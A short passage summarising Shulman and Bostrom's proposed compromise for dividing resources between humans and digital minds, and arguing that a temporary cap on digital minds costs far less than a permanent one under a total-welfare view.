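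Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for people who disagree about how to divide resources between humans and digital minds. If digital minds that are very good at turning resources into well-being received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans received the other 0.01 per cent, someone who cared only about total well-being would get 99.99 per cent of what they wanted. Humans might still get over 90 per cent of what they wanted, because the economy would be much richer than today's. They add that people who care only about the total don't mind where or when the good lives happen, so those lives could mostly be far away and far in the future.

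On that view, a temporary cap does little harm. If the resources for good lives would last ten billion years, a cap that ended after a thousand years would take up one ten-millionth of that time. A permanent cap might prevent nearly all the lives that those resources could have supported.
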